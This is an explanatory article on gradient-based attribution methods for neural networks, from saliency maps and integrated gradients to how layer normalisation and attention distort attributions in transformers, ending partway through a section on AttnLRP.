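# Gradient-based visualisation and attribution beyond convolutional networks

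## What do gradient methods compute, and what did they assume about convolutional networks?

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of arithmetic operations, most of them differentiable. It is therefore possible to calculate how fast the output would change if any one number in the series changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Backpropagation computes it for every number in one pass from the output back to the input, and training uses it to adjust the network's weights. Gradient-based explanation methods use the same procedure to study what a trained network does. They keep the weights fixed and take derivatives with respect to the input or to some value inside the network.

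Most of the standard methods appeared between 2013 and 2017, when the leading vision networks were convolutional. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of activations (a feature map) that records where its pattern occurred in the image. Researchers have since applied these methods to transformers, the design behind current language models, and to several other kinds of network. How well a method works on these networks depends on what it computes and on which assumptions about images it was built on.

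### Two tasks

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the gradient for both attribution and feature visualisation. Attribution rates how much each pixel in a given image mattered to the network's score for a class. Feature visualisation synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, to show what the unit responds to in general.

For the synthesised picture they looked for the image I that maximises

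S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the network's score for the class and λ sets a penalty on extreme pixel values. They began with a blank image, repeatedly moved the pixels in the direction of the gradient while holding the weights fixed, and added the average training image at the end. The idea of gradient ascent on an input came from Erhan and colleagues (2009), who had applied it to networks trained without labels.

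For S, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw class score, or logit, rather than the probability that the network's final step, the softmax, computes from all the logits. The softmax divides the exponential of one logit by the sum of the exponentials of all of them, so an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' logits. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were less clear. In attribution, someone must likewise choose the target, the single number to be explained, before computing any derivative.

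Synthesised images depict a model overall, so they cannot explain why it labelled a particular photograph as it did. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) sets them aside for this reason. Optimising an input is also harder for text, because words are discrete and cannot be changed gradually. The methods that follow all do attribution.

### The gradient map and gradient × input

In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights show directly how strongly each input counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given input a linear function approximates it, and the slopes of that function are the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues took the size of each slope as the pixel's score:

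Mᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Here f is the target and xᵢ is the i-th input value. For colour images, they kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. A single backward pass yields the whole map. To test the maps, they used colour segmentation to help turn them into boxes around objects, and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained only on image labels, without boxes, so the maps evidently contained information about where objects were. They included the segmentation step because the maps may have marked only the most distinctive part of an object.

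A slope is not yet a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the gap with a forecast of future capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ = $100,000 and x₂ = $1,000 are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar belongs in the second investment. Yet of the $115,000 total, the first investment supplied $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input recovers those amounts:

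Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Ancona and colleagues credit this method, gradient × input, to Shrikumar and colleagues (2016), who proposed it to sharpen attribution maps. The scores add up to the output in a linear model without a constant term, but generally not in a deep network.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that under gradient × input, a pixel with value 0 always scores 0. If black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball, however much the classifier depends on it. The method in effect treats zero as "nothing there", although nobody chose zero for that role. The product can also show an edge from the photograph where the gradient has none.

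### Saturation and integrated gradients

There is a worse problem, and one input is enough to show it. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with slope 1 from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. This flattening is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, even though x is the only input and increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. A classifier can saturate in the same way when it already has ample evidence for a class. Changing any one feature slightly then makes no difference to the output, so the gradient misses features that together determined the answer.

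Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to look at the gradient along a whole path instead of at its end. One picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and draws a straight line from it to the actual input. The score is the average gradient along the line times the distance that the input travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the path passes through the points 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 while α is below ½ and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is ½. Integrated gradients therefore gives x a score of 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral, so the method needs that many gradient computations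 instead of one.

The attributions therefore depend heavily on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision and an all-zero vector for text, and advise checking that the network's score there is close to zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate the effect of this choice in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, using f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives each input an attribution of ½, while (1, 0) gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because only x₂ changes along the path from that baseline. Both results are valid, since each compares the input with a different baseline.

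The path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but later authors found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offers four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within some class of methods, so the method's uniqueness depends on which axioms one accepts. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the line. A rule from economics, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

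### Methods that clean up the picture

Raw gradient maps of photographs look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances, and they showed a case: shifting an image by an amount no human would notice changed one pixel's derivatives markedly, while the network went on classifying the image correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting gradients:

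SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂x, with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

The SmoothGrad paper found that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well on its main network, with little change beyond 50 samples. It judged the results by eye, having no ground truth, and allowed that the speckle might reflect what the network really does. So there is better evidence that SmoothGrad makes pictures cleaner than that it makes them more accurate. Sarpong and Commey point out that the averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. SmoothGrad therefore explains a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction.

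Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. The older "deconvolution" technique of Zeiler and Fergus lets the signal through only where the signal is itself positive. Guided backpropagation demands both:

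r = R · [z > 0] · [R > 0]

R is the signal arriving from the layer above, z is the ReLU's forward input, and r is the signal passed down to the layer below. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The maps are very sharp, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they are no longer gradients, and sharpness is a poor guide to quality. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph were nearly identical. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers and the maps looked much the same.

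Selvaraju and colleagues went for a coarse map that does depend on the class. Their method, Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where each feature map Aᵏ is still a grid laid over the image. It averages the gradient over the Z positions of each map to obtain one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

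For networks of the time, L was a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which was then stretched to the size of the image. In a localisation test on VGG-16, a standard convolutional classifier, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM had a top-1 error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from the plain gradient map.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, approached the problem as bookkeeping. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score as a sum to share out. It hands the score back one layer at a time under fixed rules until it reaches the input. For a linear layer, the basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it put in:

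Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, xᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer below, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 3 and −1, so its output is 6 − 1 = 5. If the unit's relevance is 5, the rule assigns 6 to the first input and −1 to the second, which still sum to 5. This property is called conservation, and it means that the scores in every layer sum to the output being explained.

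The rule breaks down when the denominator is near zero, so a common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small constant ε to the denominator. Conservation then holds only approximately. It also fails to the extent that a layer's bias terms (constants added to the weighted sum) absorb relevance.

Ancona and colleagues proved that ε-LRP equals gradient × input with one change, although LRP doesn't look like a gradient method. Where backpropagation uses the derivative of a nonlinear function g, ε-LRP uses g(z)/z, the ratio of the function's output to its input. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP and gradient × input therefore give identical scores and share the saturation problem. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, equals ½ at zero, so the ratio becomes very large when z is close to zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the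 scores then concentrate on a few inputs and stop being meaningful.

### What the methods took from image classifiers

Pixel values vary continuously, so an image can get slightly brighter, fade linearly to black or take on a little noise, and every intermediate stage is still an image. The gradient map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all rely on this. But text consists of discrete words, and a point halfway between the vectors for two words usually doesn't correspond to any word.

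Grad-CAM depends on each cell in the last convolutional layer's feature maps still corresponding to a region of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer because the fully connected layers after it lose spatial information. A network that mixes information across all positions at every layer need not preserve this correspondence.

The networks were also piecewise linear. Springenberg and colleagues describe piecewise linear activations as standard in convolutional networks for object recognition. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, such a network is linear in its input, and the gradient describes it exactly. Multiplying activations by one another breaks this linearity, and transformers do so in every attention layer. Ancona and colleagues' common formula for gradients and LRP covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers only if they contain no multiplicative units.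 They found that DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that measures changes from a baseline, lost completeness in an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals together.

An image classifier runs once, through a fixed sequence of operations, and produces one score per class, whereas a text generator runs again for every word and takes its own earlier output as input. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) explains that in translation, the importance of a source word therefore depends on which target word the model is producing and on the words it has already produced. The attributions form a table with a row for every source word and a column for every target word, instead of a single heat map. Sarpong and Commey add that the same prompt can produce different text when the model samples its words at random.

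Some methods depend on these assumptions more than others. Guided backpropagation makes sense only with ReLUs, and Grad-CAM needs spatial maps, so Ancona and colleagues left both out of a comparison meant to cover different architectures. Integrated gradients needs only a differentiable function and a baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to two text models and a chemistry model when they introduced it. But a method that can be computed on a model may not be informative about it, and transformers cause problems even for methods that run on them without modification.

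### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word; in an image, it is usually a small square patch. The model represents each input token as a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. For text, it looks up the embedding in a learned table. Attribution methods for language models generally differentiate with respect to these vectors, since the token itself is only an index into the table.

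Each position in the sequence has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the embedding. Each layer reads the stream, computes an update and adds it to the stream. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus all the updates, and a last linear map turns it into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The updates come from attention layers, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

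In an attention layer, learned linear maps turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The query represents what a position is looking for, the key what a position offers for matching, and the value the content it passes on. The attention score between positions i and j is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length d. A softmax over all positions j turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

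sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Each such computation is an attention head with its own maps, and a layer runs several heads in parallel. The last line multiplies the weights by the values, and both depend on the input.

Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current models apply it just before an attention or feed-forward layer. The original form subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while a common simpler form divides by their root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a learned factor. Because the divisor depends on every entry, changing one entry of the input changes every entry of the output.

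The original transformer was built for translation. As Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe it, its encoder turns the source sentence into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder writes the translation token by token, attending to both those vectors and its own earlier output. Most large language models keep only the decoder, and some text classifiers keep only the encoder.

### Ablation and the deletion tests

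The obvious check on any attribution is to remove something and see what happens. Ablation means removing or replacing an input or an internal component and measuring the change in the output. Zeiler and Fergus did this to images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they covered one part of a picture at a time and watched the classifier's output. Applied to single inputs, the procedure is called leave-one-out:

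Dᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by the baseline)

Leave-one-out measures how the output changes when an input is actually removed, which no gradient does. But it requires a separate run of the network for every input, and its results depend on how much is removed at a time. Ancona and colleagues obtained quite different maps from the same photograph using grey patches of different sizes.

A single score per input also cannot represent interactions between inputs. With f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. With f = max(x₁, x₂) at the same point, removing either input leaves the output unchanged, so both score 0. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared, including leave-one-out and integrated gradients, can match the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs unless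 the network behaves linearly.

Deletion tests use ablation to evaluate other attribution methods. They are meant to measure faithfulness, the agreement between an attribution and what the network does when the scored parts change. A perturbation curve plots the target output as inputs are removed one after another, starting with the highest-scored. A steep early fall means that the ranking found inputs that mattered. The insertion version starts from an empty or blurred input and adds features in the same order, so a good ranking produces a steep rise. The area under either curve summarises it in one number, which can hide differences along the curve. When Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from a handwritten zero, the leave-one-out ranking changed the output faster at first, but the integrated-gradients ranking overtook it after about 20 pixels. Leave-one-out was better at finding pixels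 that matter individually, while integrated gradients was better at finding pixels that matter as a group.

For text, researchers more often report two numbers, which Sarpong and Commey trace to DeYoung and colleagues. Let H be the set of highest-scoring tokens:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without H)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(H alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far a classifier's predicted probability falls when the words an attribution ranks highest are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words are kept. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive. If that probability is 0.3 without the top five words and 0.8 with only those five, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1. A faithful attribution should make comprehensiveness large and sufficiency small. In translation, according to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, the drop may be in the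 log-probability of the next token or in the quality of the whole translated sentence.

All of these tests feed the network damaged inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early on that a score may drop simply because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. They could find no empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the model or in the attribution method, so they argued from axioms.

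## Why does the ordinary gradient mislead in a transformer?

Plain gradients score poorly in deletion tests on current language models. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with eight billion parameters. Their overall score is the probability of the correct next token when only the top-ranked tokens are kept, minus its probability when those tokens' embeddings are set to zero, so better rankings score higher.

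| Ranking method | Factual sentences | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

Gradient × input clearly beat a random ranking only in reading comprehension, but it can do much better on smaller models. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) tested it on a film-review classifier built from BERT, an encoder-only transformer. They began with a review made of placeholder tokens and restored the real words, highest-scored first. The area under the curve of the correct class's probability was 0.920, compared with 0.673 when the words were restored in random order. But by following the scores backwards one layer at a time, they found that two parts of the transformer distort them.

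### Layer normalisation

Suppose a layer turns the values x into the values y, and write R(xᵢ) and R(yⱼ) for their gradient × input scores. The chain rule connects the two sets of scores:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

This has the form of an LRP rule, with each yⱼ handing its score down to the xᵢ. One can therefore check whether a layer conserves the total, as LRP requires. For layer normalisation, Ali and colleagues proved that

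Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) · Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

Var is the variance of the entries of x, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With Var = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bracket equals 10⁻⁶/(1 + 10⁻⁶), or about one millionth. If the scores after the layer sum to 5, the scores before it sum to about 0.000005.

The gradient × input scores sum to zero because the normalisation layer divides a vector by its own size. If every entry doubles, the divisor also doubles and the output stays the same. The sum of the scores measures how the target changes when all the inputs grow in the same proportion, and here the target does not change.

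The individual scores need not vanish, however. Take the vector (3, 4) and divide it by its root mean square, √12.5 ≈ 3.54. Let the target be the first output, 3/3.54 ≈ 0.85. Working out the derivatives gives scores of +0.54 for the first entry and −0.54 for the second. The second entry affects the target only by enlarging the divisor, yet its score is as large in magnitude as that of the first entry, which supplies the numerator. In a heat map, the second entry would look like strong evidence against the output.

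A transformer's residual stream carries part of the signal around the normalisation before each attention or feed-forward layer. But models usually normalise the stream once more just before computing the logits, and no part of the signal bypasses that step. If we ignore biases, the scores of the final residual stream must therefore sum to almost zero, whatever the logit is.

Convolutional networks also contain normalisation layers, but these don't cause the same problem. At test time, batch normalisation, the usual kind, divides by a fixed standard deviation stored during training, so the layer is a linear map plus a constant. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) studied networks made of such normalisation layers, convolutions, average pooling, ReLUs and skip connections. They proved that multiplying each input and each bias term by its gradient and adding the results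 gives exactly the network's output. The proof excludes only the points where a ReLU switches on or off.

### Attention as a product

An attention head multiplies the content of each position by a weight, and it computes both from the same vectors. To isolate the effect, Ali and colleagues treat the value map as a separate linear layer, so that the head's output at position i is

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector at the position being read and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The query comes from another vector, x′ᵢ. They showed that the scores then obey

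Σⱼ R(xⱼ) + Σᵢ R(x′ᵢ) = Σᵢ R(oᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ Covᵢ(s, x) · ∂f/∂oᵢ

Covᵢ(s, x) is the covariance between the attention scores sᵢⱼ and the vectors xⱼ, with each position j counted in proportion to its attention weight. Conservation holds only if the last term is zero. It rarely is, because the head computes the attention scores from those same vectors.

Suppose two positions hold the numbers x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, with attention scores s₁ = 1.10 and s₂ = 0. The softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75. The weighted average of s times x is 0.824, and the product of their averages is 0.618, so the covariance is 0.206. If the target is the output itself, the attribution scores sum to 0.75 + 2 × 0.206 ≈ 1.16, with 0.96 going to position 1 and 0.21 to the query. The excess over the output varies from head to head and can be negative, so an explanation may give some heads too much credit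 and others too little.

The product of query and key inside the head is enough to show the double counting. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with single numbers, where the input X is 3, the query weight W_Q is 4 and the key weight W_K is 5.

Q = 3 × 4 = 12

K = 3 × 5 = 15

A = QK = 180

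Setting X to zero takes A from 180 to 0, a change of 180. The gradient of A with respect to X has two terms, one for the route through the query and one for the route through the key:

∂A/∂X = W_Q·K + Q·W_K = 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120

Gradient × input is therefore 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change. Each term holds the other factor at its full value, so each equals the whole 180.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) showed that gradient × input counts any product of N factors N times. Mehri and colleagues proved that the scores for a quotient of two linear functions sum to zero. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions covers all these cases. If multiplying every input by t multiplies the output by tⁿ, the scores sum to n times the output. A linear layer has n = 1, a product of two linear functions has n = 2, and a ratio of two has n = 0.

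Double counting can change the ranking of inputs because it doesn't affect all routes through a transformer equally. An input's direct contribution to the residual stream counts once, while its contribution through a product may count twice. If X had fed only the query, with the key fixed at 15, the gradient would have been 60 and the estimate a correct 180. Edin and colleagues point out that the output of a single component may feed the queries more than the keys, so no fixed correction factor suits every case. The gated feed-forward layers in many current models raise the same problem because they multiply the outputs of two linear maps.

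Integrated gradients avoids this particular error. As X goes from 0 to 3, the slope rises steadily from 0 to 120, so its average is 60 and the attribution to X is 3 × 60 = 180.

Ali and colleagues checked how much the two distortions matter in trained models by comparing the summed scores with the actual outputs. In a graph transformer that classified handwritten digits, the summed scores and outputs were almost anticorrelated, so higher outputs tended to have lower total scores. The researchers also corrected each distortion separately. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, plain gradient × input had an area under the curve of 0.847 in their word-restoring test. Correcting attention alone raised this to 0.855, and correcting normalisation alone raised it to 0.907. The other datasets mostly showed the same pattern, so normalisation seems to distort the scores more than attention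 does in these models.

### Attention self-repair

The softmax can also hide an influence altogether. Take one position and drop its index, so that sⱼ is the attention score it gives to position j and aⱼ is the resulting weight. Write gₖ = ∂f/∂aₖ for the effect on the target of a small change in weight k. Because the weights must sum to 1, raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

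∂aⱼ/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)

∂aₖ/∂sⱼ = −aₖaⱼ for k ≠ j

The chain rule adds up the effects on the target:

∂f/∂sⱼ = gⱼaⱼ(1 − aⱼ) − Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖaₖaⱼ

Since 1 − aⱼ is the sum of the other weights, this simplifies to

∂f/∂sⱼ = aⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ aₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The gradient depends on how position j differs from the other positions that receive attention. If all these positions, including j, affect the target equally, the gradient is zero.

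Edin and colleagues illustrate this with attention weights [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values [1, 1, 0]. The output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the output is the target, each g equals the corresponding value, and the gradient for the first score is

0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0

The gradient for the second score is 0 as well. Ablating the first score alone has no effect either, because the softmax moves all the weight to the second position, which holds the same value, and the output is still 1. Ablating both scores at once moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The two scores together determine the output, yet each looks irrelevant when tested alone. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

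Real softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the gradient shrinks but doesn't vanish. With weights [0.49, 0.49, 0.02] and the same values, the gradient is 0.49 × 0.02 ≈ 0.01. If only the first position held the value 1, it would be 0.49 × (0.49 + 0.02) ≈ 0.25, about 25 times as large.

Achtibat and colleagues discuss another problem with the formula. When one weight is close to 1, the others are close to 0, and the gradient almost vanishes even if the values differ. This is the saturation problem again, inside the softmax. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token may therefore pass almost no gradient to the query and key that produced that weight.

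The content at the attended position still receives a gradient, because the value reaches the output without passing through the softmax. An attribution may therefore credit the word a head copied but miss the words that determined where the head attended.

Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in language models with between one and nine billion parameters. They ranked attention weights by aⱼgⱼ and kept the sets that contained at least one weight in the top 1% and at least two weights above 0.01. They counted a case of self-repair if the standard deviation of g across those positions was less than a tenth of its mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

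These counts depend on the thresholds, which Edin and colleagues chose to get a countable set of examples. Average input length also varied, from 78 tokens for tweets to 1,184 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. The cases are a small share of the total, since even a small language model computes hundreds of sets of attention weights for every token, but they come from the sets with the most influential weights. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

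### Noise that grows with depth

Depth itself can also make gradients misleading, even in a network of linear layers and ReLUs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients with a single hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise. The slope at one input was then almost useless for predicting the slope at the next.

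The cause is the switching of the ReLUs. The gradient adds up the contributions of all the paths through the network on which every ReLU is on. In an untrained network, a typical input switches on half the units in each layer, but two typical inputs have only a quarter of the units on in common. Each additional layer therefore halves the correlation between their gradients. After L layers it is

1/2ᴸ

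For 24 layers, that is about one in 17 million. Skip connections slow the decay in correlation to (3/4)ᴸ, which is still only about 0.001 after 24 layers. Adding batch normalisation and scaling each layer's update by a factor β slows it much further, to roughly 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1.

The theory describes fully connected ReLU networks at the start of training, so it does not predict how noisy a trained transformer's gradient will be. Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen as training proceeds. Transformers have skip connections, which should reduce shattering, but they also have attention and other nonlinearities that the theory leaves out.

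Achtibat and colleagues report that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, suffered from shattering and produced noisy heat maps, but that attributions in language models were concentrated on a few tokens and had no visible noise. The researchers hypothesise that the discrete nature of text makes language models more robust, but they did not test this. Some of the noise may also cancel out, because a token's score usually sums over all the entries of its embedding, often thousands of them.

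Gradient × input attributions looked clean on text but were inaccurate. Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between two perturbation curves, one obtained by removing the lowest-scored inputs first and the other by removing the highest-scored first. A larger area is better, and a random ranking scores about zero. On a vision transformer, gradient × input scored 0.80, while the best method scored 6.19. On the language model Llama 2-7b, it scored 0.12 against a best of 2.50 for film reviews, and 0.18 against a best of 10.93 for predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. Relative to the best method, it did worse on text than on images. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main problem in language models, and the distortions in normalisation and attention are more likely causes.

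### A wrong answer or a different question?

The derivative is correct in all these examples. In the query–key example, raising X by 1%, from 3 to 3.03, raises A by about 2%, from 180 to about 183.6, as the gradient predicts. Scaling up the whole input of a normalisation layer does leave its output unchanged, and changing one of two redundant attention scores does have no effect. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to one value while the rest of the network responds as usual. The error is to treat that effect, multiplied by the value, as the value's share of the output or as the effect of removing the value.

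The network's response is not an artefact of calculus either. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation when they actually replaced the outputs of attention heads. Call the amount that a head's output adds directly to the correct token's logit its direct effect. If nothing after the head responds except the final normalisation, then replacing the head's output changes the logit by

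Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect

S and S′ are the divisor before and after the replacement. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect drops from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The smaller divisor amplifies everything that remains, which offsets part of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, that they picked because it showed the effect well. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, for the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Self-repair was also incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

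One should therefore count the compensation when predicting what will happen if a single head is removed, but probably not when asking what the model relied on. Edin and colleagues borrow an example from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier would not have saved the prisoner, so testing each soldier separately makes both seem innocent. Their responsibility appears only when one imagines stopping both. The ordinary gradient also tests one component at a time, so it can miss components that are jointly responsible for an output.

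Conservation rules out attributions that total 360 for an output of 180, but it does not determine which question to ask, because countless ways of dividing 180 have the right total. It is also not essential for a good ranking. Jantsch and colleagues gave up exact conservation at the softmax to get a more stable gradient, and their method still had the highest overall score on all three of their datasets.

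Edin and colleagues argue that the joint effect of interacting attention scores is relevant when a change would alter several of them at once, and the individual effect when it would alter only one. For a change early in a deep network, it is hard to determine which case applies, because the number of routes to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth. Their method, one of several that alter the backward pass, assumes that all the interacting scores change together, which they acknowledge may be false for some inputs and models.

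## How can the backward pass be changed to suit transformer layers?

One way to avoid these distortions is to change only the rules that carry scores back from the output to the input, which leaves the forward pass and the model's answer unchanged. Four such methods for language models appeared between 2022 and 2025. They treat normalisation the same way but handle attention differently. The main difference is whether the queries and keys receive any of the score.

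### CP-LRP: constant attention weights

Ali and colleagues proposed the simplest change, which is to treat every attention weight and the divisor in every layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. They did this by applying a stop-gradient (usually called "detach" in code) to each of these numbers, and then ran ordinary gradient × input. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, where "CP" stands for conservative propagation.

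With constant attention weights, a head is just a linear layer, so the basic LRP rule applies. Each position receives a share of the score in proportion to what it supplied:

R(xⱼ) = Σᵢ (aᵢⱼxⱼ / Σₘ aᵢₘxₘ) · R(oᵢ)

In the attention example, where the two positions hold 1 and 0 and have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the head outputs 0.75. Plain gradient × input gave 0.96 to position 1 and 0.21 to the query, whereas CP-LRP gives 0.75 to position 1 and nothing to position 2 or the query. In the normalisation example, where the vector was (3, 4) and the target was the first output, the first entry now receives the whole 0.85 and the second receives 0 instead of −0.54, because the backward pass treats the divisor as a constant.

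CP-LRP treats each head's attention weights as constants and explains only what the head copied from the positions it attended to. Arras and colleagues had earlier treated the gates of LSTM networks in the same way. CP-LRP runs at least as fast as gradient × input, and usually faster, because the gradient has fewer paths to follow, but queries and keys always get a score of zero.

### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

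Achtibat and colleagues wanted to score the queries and keys too, so AttnLRP (2024) has a rule for every operation in the head. When N factors multiply, each receives an equal share of the product's relevance R:

Rᵢ = R/N

They derived this rule both from a linear approximation and from the order-averaging rule that economists use. In the query–key example, where Q = 12, K = 15 and their product is 180, each factor receives 90. Q and K both depend on the same input X, so X receives 180 instead of 360, which matches the true effect of setting X to zero. A matrix product is a sum of such products, so the method first divides a head's output among the positions in proportion to what each supplied, then splits each share equally between the attention weight and the value.

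The half that goes to the attention weights continues back through the softmax. For an attention score sᵢ with weight aᵢ, the rule is

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

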